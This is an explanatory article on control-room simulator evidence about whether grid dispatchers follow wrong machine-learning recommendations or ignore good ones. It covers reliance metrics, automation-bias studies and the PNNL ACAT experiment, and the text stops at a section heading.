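# Do Grid Dispatchers Follow Wrong Machine Advice or Ignore Good Advice? Evidence from Control-Room Simulators

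## What dispatchers decide, and how reliance on advice is measured

A dispatcher, or grid operator, works in a control room and keeps an electricity network within its limits. No line may be overloaded, voltages must stay within their permitted range, and the network must be able to survive a contingency, meaning the possible loss of a line, a transformer or other equipment. Dispatchers have traditionally solved problems using experience and simulation software. Grid companies and research groups are now building machine-learning tools that propose solutions, which the dispatcher may accept, change or reject.

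A dispatcher using such a tool can follow a wrong recommendation or reject a right one. Reducing one of these mistakes may well increase the other, since an operator whose training has made them suspicious of the tool will probably reject some good advice along with the bad. Planting bad advice in a live control room would be irresponsible, so researchers study the question in a dispatcher simulator, a control-room replica or software model in which operators handle grid events without affecting the real grid. The conclusions a simulator study can support depend on what the experimenters count, and the counting is not straightforward.

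### A line is lost

In *Towards an AI Assistant for Power Grid Operators*, Marot, Rozier and colleagues (2020) described the job as they knew it at RTE, the French transmission company, before it had such assistants. Dispatchers are highly trained engineers because the work involves studying and planning more than following a fixed script. When they think a problem needs solving, they mostly look for solutions by hand, then check the chosen one in a simulation tool. They can reroute power by changing how lines connect, change the output of some power stations, cut consumption by a few percent, or use batteries.

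In an invented example, a storm takes out line A, which was carrying 350 megawatts (MW). That power shifts to the remaining lines in proportions set by physics. Line B goes from 300 to 500 MW, 11% over its limit of 450. Line C goes from 250 to 350 MW, well under its limit of 500, and smaller lines carry the other 50 MW. If nobody acts, line B may drop out too, its load will shift to other lines, and the failures can cascade into a blackout.

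The dispatcher needs a remedial action, meaning a step that removes the overload. Here are some candidates, with the flows each would produce.

| Candidate action | Line B (limit 450 MW) | Line C (limit 500 MW) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 500 | 350 | B overloaded |
| Switch lines at the northern substation | 420 | 430 | Both within limits, almost free |
| Switch lines at the eastern substation | 480 | 370 | B still overloaded |
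| Switch lines at the western substation | 330 | 520 | B relieved, C overloaded |
| Shift 100 MW from one power station to another | 440 | 340 | Both within limits, at a price |

Dispatchers have to build such a table themselves, one row at a time. They think of a candidate action, enter it in the study tool, run a power-flow calculation (which works out how much each line would carry) and read the result. A proper check also repeats the calculation for the next contingency, since an action that clears line B is of little use if losing one more transformer would then bring down the area. A real network offers far more than five candidates, so an experienced dispatcher goes straight to the switch that worked last time. Marot and colleagues expected this habit to work less well as wind and solar power make flows more variable, and noted that an operator can need months of study to learn a different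 system.

Timing also limits the choice. Switching a line is quick, but starting a power station sometimes takes hours, so a dispatcher may have to decide to start one before the overload occurs, based on a forecast.

### What a recommendation adds, and how it can be wrong

*On the Definition of Robustness and Resilience of AI Agents* (Tjhay, Bessa and Paulos, 2025) describes how the same job would be done with a machine-learning assistant. The dispatcher watches the network in five-minute steps and identifies when action is needed, while software may trigger an alert or sort out which situations need a human. The dispatcher picks a problem, and the model recommends a remedial action, along with its predicted effect and a degree of confidence. The dispatcher then accepts the recommendation, asks for more information or an explanation, or looks for another action, either with a second program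 that explores alternatives or by the old method of manual simulation.

According to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (2025), the transmission company TenneT has a tool called GridOptions that recommends remedial actions up to 24 hours ahead. It offers several plans instead of one, and human operators keep full control. In *Orchestrating Power Grid Studies with Multi-Agent AI and MCP Servers*, Picault and Goubet (2026) propose an assistant that they argue could cut study time significantly by searching a range of solutions too large to cover by hand.

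In the invented event, the dispatcher would see only the northern switch and would not have to read the other rows. But the dispatcher also used those rows to judge whether the northern switch was a good idea. A careful operator can still run the recommended action through the study tool, though this takes some of the time that the recommendation saved.

The recommendation could be wrong in several ways. The eastern switch would be ineffective, and the western switch would do harm elsewhere in the grid. Shifting generation would be needlessly costly, because a switch that costs almost nothing solves the problem. Tjhay and colleagues measure unnecessary actions as a separate fault, because a model working from disturbed data may recommend them without causing any failure. Even the northern switch would be wrong if it went against procedure, for example because a maintenance crew was working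 in the substation or a neighbouring control room had to agree first. *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems* (2026) gives a longer list of what an AI output for the grid must respect: voltage limits, thermal ratings (the heat a line can stand), generation constraints, the feasibility of the power flow, restoration requirements, and the constraints of users and devices.

These differences matter for any experiment because the study tool exposes some kinds of wrong advice but not others. One power-flow run shows that the eastern and western switches are wrong. The same run on the generation shift shows no problem, and a dispatcher would have to test the northern switch as well to discover that the money was wasted. The maintenance crew is not part of the calculation at all. Tjhay and colleagues point out that missing or erroneous data can be common in real grids and that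 small changes in the input can upset data-driven models. If the study tool uses the same faulty measurement as the advice, checking the advice will only confirm the mistake. The percentage of wrong recommendations that operators followed is therefore hard to interpret without knowing what was wrong with the recommendations and what the operators had available to notice it.

Advice can also be partly wrong. In *Can AR Embedded Visualizations Foster Appropriate Reliance on AI in Spatial Decision-Making?* (2025), a study unrelated to power grids, a simulated AI suggested the best target in five trials, a middling one in two and the worst in one. The experimenters scored these suggestions as 1, 0.5 and 0, for an average accuracy of 0.75. A grid experiment could similarly score the overpriced plan as half wrong, but the usual measures count advice as either right or wrong, and so does the rest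 of this section.

### Two kinds of error and two rates

Psychologists call it automation bias when a person relies on a machine's output instead of checking the evidence themselves. It leads to two kinds of error. In a commission error, the operator does something wrong because the machine advised it, as when the dispatcher carries out the western switch the tool recommended and line C overloads. In an omission error, the operator misses a problem because the machine did not report it. The dispatcher would have missed the overload on line B, for example, if the software had issued no alert when line A went down and the dispatcher had been relying on it to monitor the lines.

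For recommendations, the basic measures are two fractions:

Over-reliance rate = wrong recommendations followed ÷ all wrong recommendations given

Under-reliance rate = correct recommendations rejected ÷ all correct recommendations given

An experimenter needs wrong-advice trials, simulator runs in which the recommendation is wrong by design, to measure the over-reliance rate. Neither fraction counts omission errors, because the tool made no recommendation for the operator to accept or reject. To measure those errors, a study must include problems that the tool does not report and count how many the operators miss.

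Two rates are needed because a log of how often dispatchers accept advice doesn't show whether they accept the correct recommendations or the wrong ones. In a hypothetical example, two teams each receive the same 100 recommendations, of which 80 are correct and 20 are wrong.

| | Team A | Team B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct recommendations followed (of 80) | 56 | 48 |
| Wrong recommendations followed (of 20) | 7 | 15 |
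| Recommendations accepted in all (of 100) | 63 | 63 |
| Over-reliance rate | 7 ÷ 20 = 35% | 15 ÷ 20 = 75% |
| Under-reliance rate | 24 ÷ 80 = 30% | 32 ÷ 80 = 40% |

Both teams accept 63 of 100 recommendations, so their acceptance logs show the same total. But Team A accepts correct advice twice as often as wrong advice (70% against 35%), while Team B accepts wrong advice more often than correct advice (75% against 60%). Team B makes the right call 53 times in 100, by following 48 correct recommendations and rejecting 5 wrong ones. If it had chosen 63 recommendations to accept at random, it could have expected about 58 right calls. The under-reliance rate and the over-reliance rate are also misleading when reported alone. A team that accepted everything would have an under-reliance rate of zero and an over-reliance rate of 100%.

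The under-reliance rate needs particular care on a power grid because an overload may have several good solutions. A dispatcher who rejects the northern switch and shifts generation instead has turned down correct advice but still prevented an outage. Some of Team A's 24 rejections could be sound decisions like this, which is a reason to record the state of the grid at the end of each run as well as whether the dispatcher clicked "accept" or "reject".

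In *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, Guo and colleagues (2024) object that the conventional definition of appropriate reliance is all-or-nothing, and they separate the reasons a person's reliance can go wrong. The person may misjudge how likely the AI is to be correct, or may judge that well but use a poor rule for deciding when to follow it. The researcher may also have assumed the wrong values. For example, a dispatcher who pays for generation when a free switching action is available may be more afraid of a stuck breaker than the experimenter is. An under-reliance rate doesn't distinguish between these cases, though only some of them call for more training.

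### What would the operator have done alone?

Team A followed seven wrong recommendations, but the tool may not have caused all seven errors. Operators tend to make a particular mistake with some overloads, and a model trained on past operations may well make it too. To estimate the tool's effect, researchers can give the same events to comparable operators who get no advice. Suppose this control group chooses the wrongly recommended action in 4 of the 20 events where the tool is wrong. The advice then accounts for about 3 of Team A's 7 errors and 11 of Team B's 15. The benefit of correct advice can be estimated in the same way. If the control group finds the recommended action in 44 of the 80 events where the tool is right, correct advice has brought Team A 12 more good decisions and Team B only 4, although the teams followed 56 and 48 correct recommendations. A control group is also needed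 for omission errors, because unaided dispatchers overlook things too.

In another design, each operator answers twice, first after studying the event and again after seeing the recommendation. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, took this sequence from older research on human advisers and built two measures on it. They objected that the simpler rates don't distinguish people the AI persuaded from people who already agreed with it, and argued that it matters ethically whether the AI led someone into an error or the person would have made it anyway.

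Their first measure, relative AI reliance (RAIR), shows how often right advice repairs a wrong first answer:

RAIR = cases with a wrong first answer, right advice and a right final answer ÷ all cases with a wrong first answer and right advice

Relative self-reliance (RSR) shows how often a right first answer survives wrong advice:

RSR = cases with a right first answer, wrong advice and a right final answer ÷ all cases with a right first answer and wrong advice

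Both measures run from 0 to 1, where 1 is ideal. They exclude cases where the advice matches the person's first answer, because those cases don't show whether the person relied on the advice or on their own judgment.

Suppose the two teams' first answers match those of the unaided group. Where the tool is right, they start with 44 right answers and 36 wrong ones. Where the tool is wrong, they start with 12 right answers, 4 that match the tool's mistake and 4 that are wrong in some other way. Suppose also that nobody changes an answer that matches the tool's.

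With good advice, Team A then corrects 12 of its 36 wrong first answers, for a RAIR of 33%. With bad advice, it keeps 9 of its 12 right first answers, for an RSR of 75%. Team A makes seven errors of over-reliance. In four, the operator's first answer already matched the bad advice, and in three, the operator abandoned a right answer. Team B has a RAIR of 11% (4 of 36) and an RSR of 33% (4 of 12). Its fifteen errors include the same four matches, eight abandoned right answers, and three cases in which the operator switched from one wrong action to another. After advice, Team A has nine more right answers than it had at first, while Team B has four fewer. The tool therefore makes Team B's results worse than having no tool, even though 80% of its recommendations are correct.

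The three swapped errors count toward neither ratio. Schemmer and colleagues studied two-way choices, which have only one wrong answer, so such swaps were impossible. Dispatchers choosing among dozens of grid actions can swap one wrong answer for another, and researchers have to report those cases separately.

The name of a measure doesn't show which fraction a study has used. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments and found little agreement on measures. Ten used over- and under-reliance in roughly the sense of the simple rates above, and ten used the approach of Schemmer and colleagues. The review's own appendix defines over-reliance as the number of right first answers that advice turned wrong, divided by all cases in which the person and the AI at first disagreed. For Team A, this gives 3 out of 52, or 6%. The same team's seven acceptances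 of wrong advice gave 35% under the simple rate, and the share of its right first answers lost to wrong advice (one minus the RSR) is 25%. Percentages from different studies can therefore differ only because the studies used different fractions, so comparing them requires checking the denominators.

Asking twice also has a drawback, because it makes operators work the problem out for themselves before they see the advice, a step that a busy dispatcher with a recommendation already on the screen may skip. The procedure could easily make people look more independent than they would be on shift. An unaided control group avoids this problem, but it can show only the average effect of advice on a group, not whose mind the advice changed.

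In a study by Schemmer and colleagues, lay crowd workers judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. Among the 100 who received advice without explanations, RAIR was about 30% and RSR about 72%, so they rejected most of the advice that could have helped them and most of the advice that could have hurt them. The experimenters had picked reviews so that the advice was wrong half the time, although the model was right in 86% of cases. This provided plenty of wrong advice to study, but people who sense that advice is little better than chance have good reason to ignore it, and a dispatcher would not keep using such a tool for long.

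### Trust is something else

Reliance is what an operator does with the tool's advice, while trust is what the operator believes or feels about the tool. Researchers usually measure trust with a questionnaire, which is much easier than measuring reliance, but the two don't always match. Schemmer and colleagues give the example of a client who distrusts a bank adviser but still concludes that the advice is the best option available. The reverse also happens, when someone who generally trusts an adviser overrules a particular piece of advice.

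Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI*, likewise treat over-reliance as behaviour. They observe that people also rely on a system to save time or to reduce their workload (the mental demand of the task). A dispatcher with three alarms open might accept a recommendation from a tool he thinks is mediocre because he has no time to run the study himself.

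Experiments outside the control room support this. In think-aloud sessions and interviews, *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) found students who trusted human experts more than AI but relied more on the AI. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.425 between how much participants said they relied on an AI system and how often they followed its advice, so stated reliance accounted for only 18% of the variation in behaviour.

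Trust ratings can miss large differences in how people rely on advice. Nguyen, Mai Xuan and colleagues (2026), in *Conversational versus Dashboard Explainable AI for UAV Intrusion Detection*, asked 57 people with some experience of AI or machine learning, none of them recruited as grid operators, to check 20 alerts about attacks on drone networks. The AI was right on 14 and wrong on 6. Average trust ratings were almost the same for participants who could question the system in a chat (4.23) and those who used a dashboard (4.20). But relative self-reliance, the share of correct judgements that people kept when the AI contradicted them, was 0.11 with the chat and 0.29 with the dashboard, so chat users gave up nearly nine in ten of those judgements. These values are rough, because each group had only about 19 people and each person saw six wrong alerts. The reported significance test also covers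 three groups at once, including one without explanations.

There is very little direct evidence from the grid. The review by Raees and Papangelis lists no grid tasks, and 20 of its 22 studies tested lay people. No published trial seems to have given dispatchers deliberately wrong machine-learning advice and counted how often they followed it.

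## The case that dispatchers will follow wrong advice

There has been no trial on dispatchers, so people who expect them to follow wrong advice argue from a psychological mechanism and from experiments on other control tasks. Their argument starts from the effort it takes to check a tool that is nearly always right, and it doesn't assume that dispatchers are lazy or gullible.

Suppose a dispatcher needs three minutes to run a recommended action through the study tool and read the resulting flows, and the assistant is wrong once in 100 recommendations. Checking every recommendation then takes five hours for each error found. If the assistant improves until it is wrong once in 1,000, that rises to 50 hours. A dispatcher who begins to skip checks will probably see no ill effect for a long time, and may conclude that the checks were unnecessary.

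Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, described a feedback loop in which good advice raises trust, people put less effort into checking, nothing bad happens, and the habit grows. A second loop lowers trust when people see the aid fail. In an experiment with 88 engineering students, they found that failures had a stronger effect than good experience. But a good aid seldom fails, so it seldom sets off the second loop. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports that complacency, meaning too little monitoring of a machine that usually works, is more likely with highly reliable systems.

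Grid dispatchers may get even less feedback that would correct their mistakes. Marot and colleagues mention a common complaint that control rooms poorly monitor the consequences of their operations, which deprives operators of feedback. Some wrong actions also have no visible effect. For example, if a switching action leaves the network unable to survive the loss of one more transformer, nobody will notice unless that transformer fails.

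The last step in the argument is that dispatchers who no longer search for solutions get less practice at judging them. When the rare bad recommendation comes, they are less likely to check it and less able to see what is wrong with it.

### Bainbridge's ironies and RTE's warning

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic version of this argument in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), a paper about industrial control that used power grids as an early example. She argued that designers automate a process partly because they consider human operators unreliable, but leave those operators the tasks nobody knew how to automate, which tend to be rare and difficult. The operators therefore need more skill than before and get less practice. Bainbridge added that the first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, and that later generations could not be expected to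 have the same skills.

Her point about monitoring also applies to recommendations. If a computer processes more factors than a person can, and faster, the operator can't check in real time whether its decisions are correct. The operator can only judge whether the result looks acceptable, and a wrong recommendation may well look acceptable.

Much of her paper concerns automation that acts on its own while an operator watches, whereas a grid assistant only proposes actions. Marot and colleagues at RTE thought her warning still applied, and counted over-reliance and loss of skill among the most damaging pitfalls for control rooms. Operators today have deep knowledge of the equipment and physics of their part of the grid. Persuasive recommendations could lead them to rely too heavily on the system and gradually lose that knowledge, with potentially catastrophic results when the system fails.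 Marot and colleagues recommended regular training, continued manual problem-solving, and an assistant that reports how the grid evolved after each action. They were warning about their own proposed design and had not tested the warning on operators.

In the same paper, Marot and colleagues borrow a distinction from psychology between fast intuition, which proposes actions, and slow reasoning, which in familiar situations accepts them without much thought. They wanted the AI to strengthen operators' intuition and leave decisions to their reasoning. But over-reliance might arise if dispatchers treat the AI's proposals like their own hunches, because they would then accept most of them with little thought.

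### Wrong advice compared with missing advice

In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) tested what happens when a reliable aid fails for the first time. Participants diagnosed faults in a simulation of environmental process control. A control group worked without an aid. The other participants had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, so that they came to depend on it, and then failed unexpectedly. For one group the advice disappeared, and for another it was wrong. Earlier comparisons of wrong and missing advice had been hard to interpret because participants did not have the same reason to expect both kinds of failure.

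When the aid was correct, it made diagnosis faster and more accurate and reduced workload. When it failed, speed, accuracy and workload all got worse. Participants whose advice disappeared took longer and were somewhat less accurate, but wrong advice reduced accuracy much more.

The likely reason is that operators notice when advice is missing. They know they have to make the diagnosis themselves, so they go back to the evidence, which takes time, and they may make a few mistakes because they are out of practice. A wrong diagnosis looks just like the earlier correct ones, so nothing prompts operators to go back to the evidence, and they already have a specific answer to act on.

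The invented storm from the previous section shows the difference. A dispatcher who gets no recommendation has to try the candidate switches one by one, and will be slow. A dispatcher who sees the western switch recommended may check that it relieves line B, which it does, and never look at line C, which it overloads. (Omission errors are another matter, because the dispatcher then has no sign that anything is missing.)

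Wickens and colleagues concluded that wrong advice is the more problematic failure, and recommended that decision aids show when their advice is less certain. Their evidence concerns a tool's first, unexpected error after a perfect run, and doesn't show how often people follow wrong advice from a tool they already know to be fallible.

### How many people followed the wrong diagnosis

Manzey and colleagues provide percentages from a closely related experiment, in which they trained 56 engineering students to supervise a simulated life-support system in a space capsule. The system runs itself until a part such as a valve or sensor breaks. An alarm then comes on, and the operator has to identify the fault, order the right repair and keep conditions stable by hand for the 60 seconds the repair takes. Fourteen students did this unaided. The other 42 had an aid that came in three versions. All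 three displayed a diagnosis, one also listed the necessary actions, and another carried them out.

The experimenters told the aided students that the aid was highly but not perfectly reliable, and warned them to check each diagnosis before ordering a repair. Checking meant opening two to four readings and, for the hardest faults, trying some control actions. In the main experiment, the aid gave 18 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Of the 42 aided students, 18 (43%) followed the wrong diagnosis. The rate ranged from 36% to 50% across versions of the aid, a difference too small to mean much with 14 students per group. Of the 14 unaided students, 13 identified the same fault correctly, so the advice seems to have caused most of the errors.

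Surprisingly, 11 of the 18 students who followed the wrong diagnosis had opened every reading they needed to see that it was wrong. Over time, students opened fewer of the readings that were useful but not essential, but they still opened about 93% of the necessary ones. Students who caught the error spent longer than usual on each reading, while those who missed it spent no longer than on a routine fault. Manzey and colleagues suggested that the students who missed the error despite checking had looked at the readings without taking them in.

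*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) distinguishes weak automation bias, in which people don't consult the contradictory evidence, from strong automation bias, in which they know about it and follow the machine anyway. The 11 students fit neither category well, since they opened the evidence but apparently didn't take it in. In their second experiment, Manzey and colleagues stopped the simulation right after the student's decision and asked what the student had checked and seen. The answers suggested that people can follow wrong advice because they skip checks, check inattentively, or notice the contradiction and discount it.

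The argument from declining checks needs correcting because dispatchers can keep checking even after it has become a formality. A log showing that they ran the study tool before every action wouldn't prove that they would catch a bad action.

The evidence for fading skill is much weaker. When the aided students went back to working by hand, their diagnoses were as accurate as before and faster. Only the group whose aid had carried out the repairs got slightly worse, and only at keeping the oxygen level stable. Two days in a laboratory can't reproduce years in a control room, so this result neither confirms nor refutes Bainbridge, and the claim that dispatchers lose their skill is still largely an extrapolation.

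The students did better with the aid even though many followed its mistake. For the 18 faults where the advice was correct, they got nearly every diagnosis right, and 57% got the last one right despite the wrong advice, so they averaged about 0.4 errors each. The unaided students got about 91% of the same 18 faults right and averaged about 1.7 errors each over the whole set. At these rates, the aid would do more harm than good only if more than about a fifth of its diagnoses were wrong, assuming that people continued to follow it as readily. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* cites earlier research with a similar result, which found that aids may become worse than no aid when their reliability falls below 70–75%.

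People who worry about wrong advice can accept this arithmetic and still object to counting all errors equally, because one switching action that sets off a cascading failure could do more harm than a great many slow or expensive decisions. Their strongest argument is that machine advice could lead to rare, severe errors even though it may well improve the average decision.

### What is different about a grid

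A trained student could keep all nine of the capsule's possible malfunctions in mind, but a dispatcher chooses from a far larger set of actions. Marot and colleagues report that RTE wanted operators to use at least twice as much of the grid's flexibility as they do today, more often and in more varied ways. An assistant that achieved this would often recommend actions the dispatcher had never tried, and memory would be little help in recognising a bad one.

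An action can also have effects far from the equipment that the dispatcher switches. Air traffic control has a similar problem, because a manoeuvre that separates two aircraft can send one of them towards a third. *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction* (Wickens, 2021) describes experiments in which a reliable aid recommended such a manoeuvre. The 48 participants, all with air traffic control experience, performed worse when the aid made this first error than when its advice was right, though a display of the aircraft's vertical positions greatly reduced the difference.

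Wrong recommendations will probably also be more common on harder problems. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an experiment on steering ships past each other, the researchers programmed the aid to err in this way because they considered it highly plausible for real tools. If the same is true of grid assistants, dispatchers will tend to get bad advice when they have most difficulty working out the answer themselves. More of them would then follow it, although some would have made a mistake without it too. By contrast, Manzey and colleagues chose a fault that nearly all unaided students could solve.

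The best reason to expect dispatchers to do better than 43% is that a study tool would show them the overload on line C directly. That is much harder to overlook than a mismatch between a set of readings and a diagnosis, which the students had to work out for themselves.

This protection is incomplete, though. Marot and colleagues note that some operators run many simulations while others rely on their expertise, so the amount of checking varies from person to person. The workflow they describe also uses snapshots of the grid, which leaves operators to judge longer-term consequences themselves. An action can look safe in a simulation of the grid at nine o'clock but cause an overload at eleven, or conflict with an outage that nobody has entered yet. If the assistant displays its own predicted flows next to the recommendation, a busy dispatcher may also accept those instead of running an independent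 check.

Written procedures can forbid certain actions or require a power-flow study before any switching. They should catch advice that breaks a known rule, but much of a dispatcher's work falls outside these procedures, and a compulsory check can become a formality like the students' readings. Colleagues on shift can also help, because they may know about the maintenance crew that the study tool leaves out. They help most if they form their own view before seeing the recommendation, since the same plausible answer may otherwise persuade both them and the dispatcher.

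### The participants were not dispatchers

The main objection to all this evidence is that the people tested were not dispatchers. The students in the study by Manzey and colleagues had one four-and-a-half-hour training session and some practice with the aid, and they faced no consequences for a wrong repair in a simulated capsule. Dispatchers train for far longer, would often have their own opinion about a recommended switch, and know that a mistake could black out a city.

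Proponents reply that expertise has not protected people in other fields. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 flight-simulator study in which 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% who made that error with a traditional checklist. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) found complacency in experts as well as novices and concluded that simple practice doesn't overcome it. However, pilots and air traffic controllers don't have a dispatcher's study tool, so these results show that experts can make the error, but not how often dispatchers would.

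Bainbridge's argument offers another reply to the objectors, who have in mind dispatchers who learned to run the grid without an assistant. Dispatchers who start in ten years may accept recommendations from their first week and have far less experience of finding solutions alone, so a trial with today's experts could underestimate the risk. This is plausible, but it also makes the view hard to test now, and a utility could prevent much of the problem by having new dispatchers practise without the tool.

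A more technical objection is that the failures took participants by surprise. Wickens and colleagues measured responses to the first failure after a perfect run, as did Manzey and colleagues in the capsule experiment where the failure followed 18 correct diagnoses. Dispatchers would probably see an assistant make mistakes while their company was still testing it. Manzey and colleagues cite two earlier studies with a similar task, in which 21% and 75% of participants followed a wrong diagnosis, and people who had never experienced a failure were more inclined to skip verification. The 43% may therefore be too high for operators who have already seen their tool go wrong.

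But most dispatchers might never see a very good tool fail. In *Black Swans, Complacency and Automation Bias*, Wickens considers automation that fails 0.1% of the time across all its users but has never failed as far as the typical user knows. A dispatcher with such a tool could first see it fail years after their last training course. Wickens recommends letting people experience a failure during training so that they don't encounter their first one at work.

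## The case that dispatchers will ignore good advice

Other researchers expect dispatchers to ignore good advice. An experienced dispatcher knows the network, has procedures to follow in most emergencies and will have to answer for the result, so he or she may disregard an unfamiliar tool even when it is right. This mistake is harder to notice than a wrong switching action, because a dispatcher who ignores a nearly free solution and pays for extra generation still clears the overload. But when the dispatcher can't find a solution alone, ignoring the tool could lead to a blackout, just as following a bad recommendation could.

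People who build tools for control rooms often describe operators as reluctant to use new ones. The web page for *Black Lightning*, a project at the US government's Pacific Northwest National Laboratory (PNNL) on fitting machine learning into operators' work, describes operators as generally sceptical of new tools and adds that developers often work without their input. A project summary on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects, attributes the underuse of AI methods that had shown promise in pilots to the reluctance of planners and operators. Neither page gives a measurement of this reluctance, and both projects exist partly to overcome it.

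### Why an expert might refuse

*Transmission Operator Workflows for Real-Time Reliability Studies* (Anderson, Kincic and colleagues, 2024) explains more fully how operators decide. It draws on a psychological model, first developed for firefighters, in which experts consider one action at a time instead of comparing a list of options. An expert recognises the situation as similar to an earlier one, thinks of an action that would probably work, and runs through it mentally. If it seems good enough, the expert does it, and otherwise thinks of another.

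In their example, three parallel lines connect two substations. One is out of service, and the other two are each at about 70% of their limit. An operator can see at once that if either fails, the last line will have to carry about 140% of its limit, an overload of about 40%. The contingency software, which calculates the effect of each possible loss, puts the overload at 34.8%. The operator's unaided estimate is close enough to act on.

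An experienced operator may therefore already have an answer when a recommendation appears, and will want a reason to change it. Operators usually have good answers to familiar problems, so they lose little by ignoring advice about them. But Anderson and colleagues add that the size of an action's effect is very difficult to estimate when the grid is in an unusual state. Advice would be most valuable in that situation, but an operator used to ignoring it on ordinary days might still ignore it.

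The same report contrasts operators with power system engineers, who often have advanced degrees and appreciate new algorithms. Operators in the United States more often come from line crews, substations or the power plants of naval vessels, and they base decisions on experience, procedures and conversations with other people. They also expect extreme consistency and accuracy from any tool. These are generalisations, but they matter for the main experiment on this question because the person tested was an engineer.

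### The ACAT experiment

Wenskovitch, Jefferson and colleagues (2022), in *A Methodology for Evaluating Operator Usage of Machine Learning Recommendations*, tried out a prototype called ACAT, the AI-Based Contingency Action Tool. Its developers at PNNL had simulated many grid states, identified the violations each contingency would cause, and trained a neural network on the results. When a new problem arose, an algorithm compared the grid's current state with known stable states and worked out a series of steps towards one of them. The network then checked whether those steps would cause further violations, and the recommendation appeared as text on a large monitor.

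ACAT was at level 3 on a nine-point scale of technological readiness, which means its developers had shown that the core idea could work but had not demonstrated it in a realistic setting. They had trained it on a single model grid with a fixed layout. Because the tool was immature, the results are now of historical interest and can't show how dispatchers would treat a good one.

The experiment took place in PNNL's replica of a utility control room, with one participant. A companion paper, *Operator Insights and Usability Evaluation of Machine Learning Assistance* (Wenskovitch, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), describes him as a research engineer with a doctorate in power systems who had worked for several utilities and knew real-time control-room operation. It attributes the choice of a single participant to COVID restrictions and the time required. He had never used ACAT, the test grid or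 its operations manual, so he began with a training session.

The test grid was a standard research model with 118 buses, the points where lines, generators and loads connect. He worked through seven scenarios, each of which began with a contingency that would cause overloads, bad voltages or worse. One console represented the live grid, another served as a study tool, and he had a paper copy of the manual. He did every scenario with and without ACAT, on different days, and was free to ignore its recommendations. He also did three of the scenarios a second time without ACAT.

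Wenskovitch and colleagues scored each solution in two ways. The system penalty adds up how far the grid still exceeds its limits, so zero means no violations remain. The action penalty counts the operator's switching operations and adds the size of any changes in generation. Solutions with a lower action penalty cost less and involve less wear and risk.

| Scenario | Which run came first | Seconds taken, without / with ACAT | Action penalty on the live console, without / with ACAT |
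|---|---|---|---|
| Line loss, high voltage in the north (easy) | Without | 591 / 0 | 2.29 / 1.20 |
| Line loss, high voltage in the west (easy) | Not stated | 462 / 103 | 77.09 / 295.57 |
| Line loss, overloads on long lines (easy) | With | 417 / 630 | 567.80 / 491.35 |
| Transformer loss at KANAWH-CABINC (medium) | Without | 468 / 918 | 368.93 / 182.30 |
| Line loss, risk of voltage collapse (medium) | With | 605 / 721 | 447.54 / 592.28 |
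| Transformer loss, voltage collapse in the west (medium) | With | 289 / 148 | 203.43 / 370.45 |
| Line loss, possible blackout (hard) | With | 560 / 746 | 565.31 / 876.23 |

The zero in the first row comes from a run in which the participant entered a solution he remembered from an earlier attempt. He was slower with ACAT in four scenarios and faster in three. ACAT had no significant effect on completion time (p = 0.69), although a test on so few runs by one person would detect only a large effect.

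The order of the runs makes the times hard to interpret. In three of the four scenarios where he was slower with ACAT, he was also seeing the problem for the first time. The two informative cases are those where the order should have had the opposite effect. He was faster with ACAT in the western transformer loss, even though he had never seen the scenario, and much slower with it at KANAWH-CABINC, even though he had already solved the same problem.

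### Trust and workload

After each run, the participant rated his trust from 1 to 5 on a questionnaire. The items covered how reliable, competent and understandable the system seemed, as well as his faith in it and personal attachment to it. After the runs without ACAT, he answered the same items about the operating procedures. In five of the seven scenarios, he trusted ACAT less than the procedures on every component, with averages of 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures.

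These ratings fit the view that experts prefer procedures, but loyalty to a familiar manual can't explain them, because this manual was new to him too. He told the researchers that he didn't know the procedures well, though he did know the kind of reasoning behind them. His trust in the procedures was only middling, so the gap comes at least as much from his low opinion of ACAT as from a high opinion of the manual.

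In the hard scenario, the study tool's calculation found no solution, which left the expert with the procedures and, in one run, ACAT. This would seem to be when an expert is most likely to rely on a recommender. He cleared every violation in the run with ACAT and all but a trace in the run without it, but he still rated the procedures much higher than ACAT.

The evidence on workload is weaker. He rated mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration on the NASA Task Load Index, a standard questionnaire about the demands of a task. His average ratings ranged from 1.29 to 1.86 on a scale from 0 to 5 and differed very little between the two conditions.

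Wenskovitch and colleagues also recorded his heartbeat, because the intervals between beats vary less when a person is working harder mentally. The recordings indicated a higher workload with ACAT in three scenarios, and on some of the heartbeat measures in a fourth. Workload was higher without ACAT at KANAWH-CABINC, mixed in one scenario, and could not be measured in the one he solved from memory. They later describe the readings in the hard scenario as similar in both conditions, although it was one of the three where workload was higher with ACAT.

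In the companion paper, Wenskovitch and colleagues suggest that he distrusted the recommendations and thought too critically about them. That is possible, but a simpler explanation is that each problem was new to him on the first run, which may have raised his heart readings. The ACAT run came first in three of the four scenarios where the readings were higher with ACAT, and the unaided run came first at KANAWH-CABINC, where they were higher without it.

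One questionnaire answer supports the worry about experts more directly. The participant gave his own performance the highest possible rating in every scenario, including the western transformer loss, where violations remained both times. In the run with ACAT, he found a plan in the study tool that cleared them all, but on the live console he skipped one step, switching a reactor (a device that lowers voltage), because he was confident that fewer actions would be enough. The system penalty rose from zero to 78.99. The researchers don't report whether the skipped step came from ACAT, so this isn't a clear case of rejected advice, but it shows an expert preferring his own judgment to a plan he had just tested.

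### The transformer loss at KANAWH-CABINC

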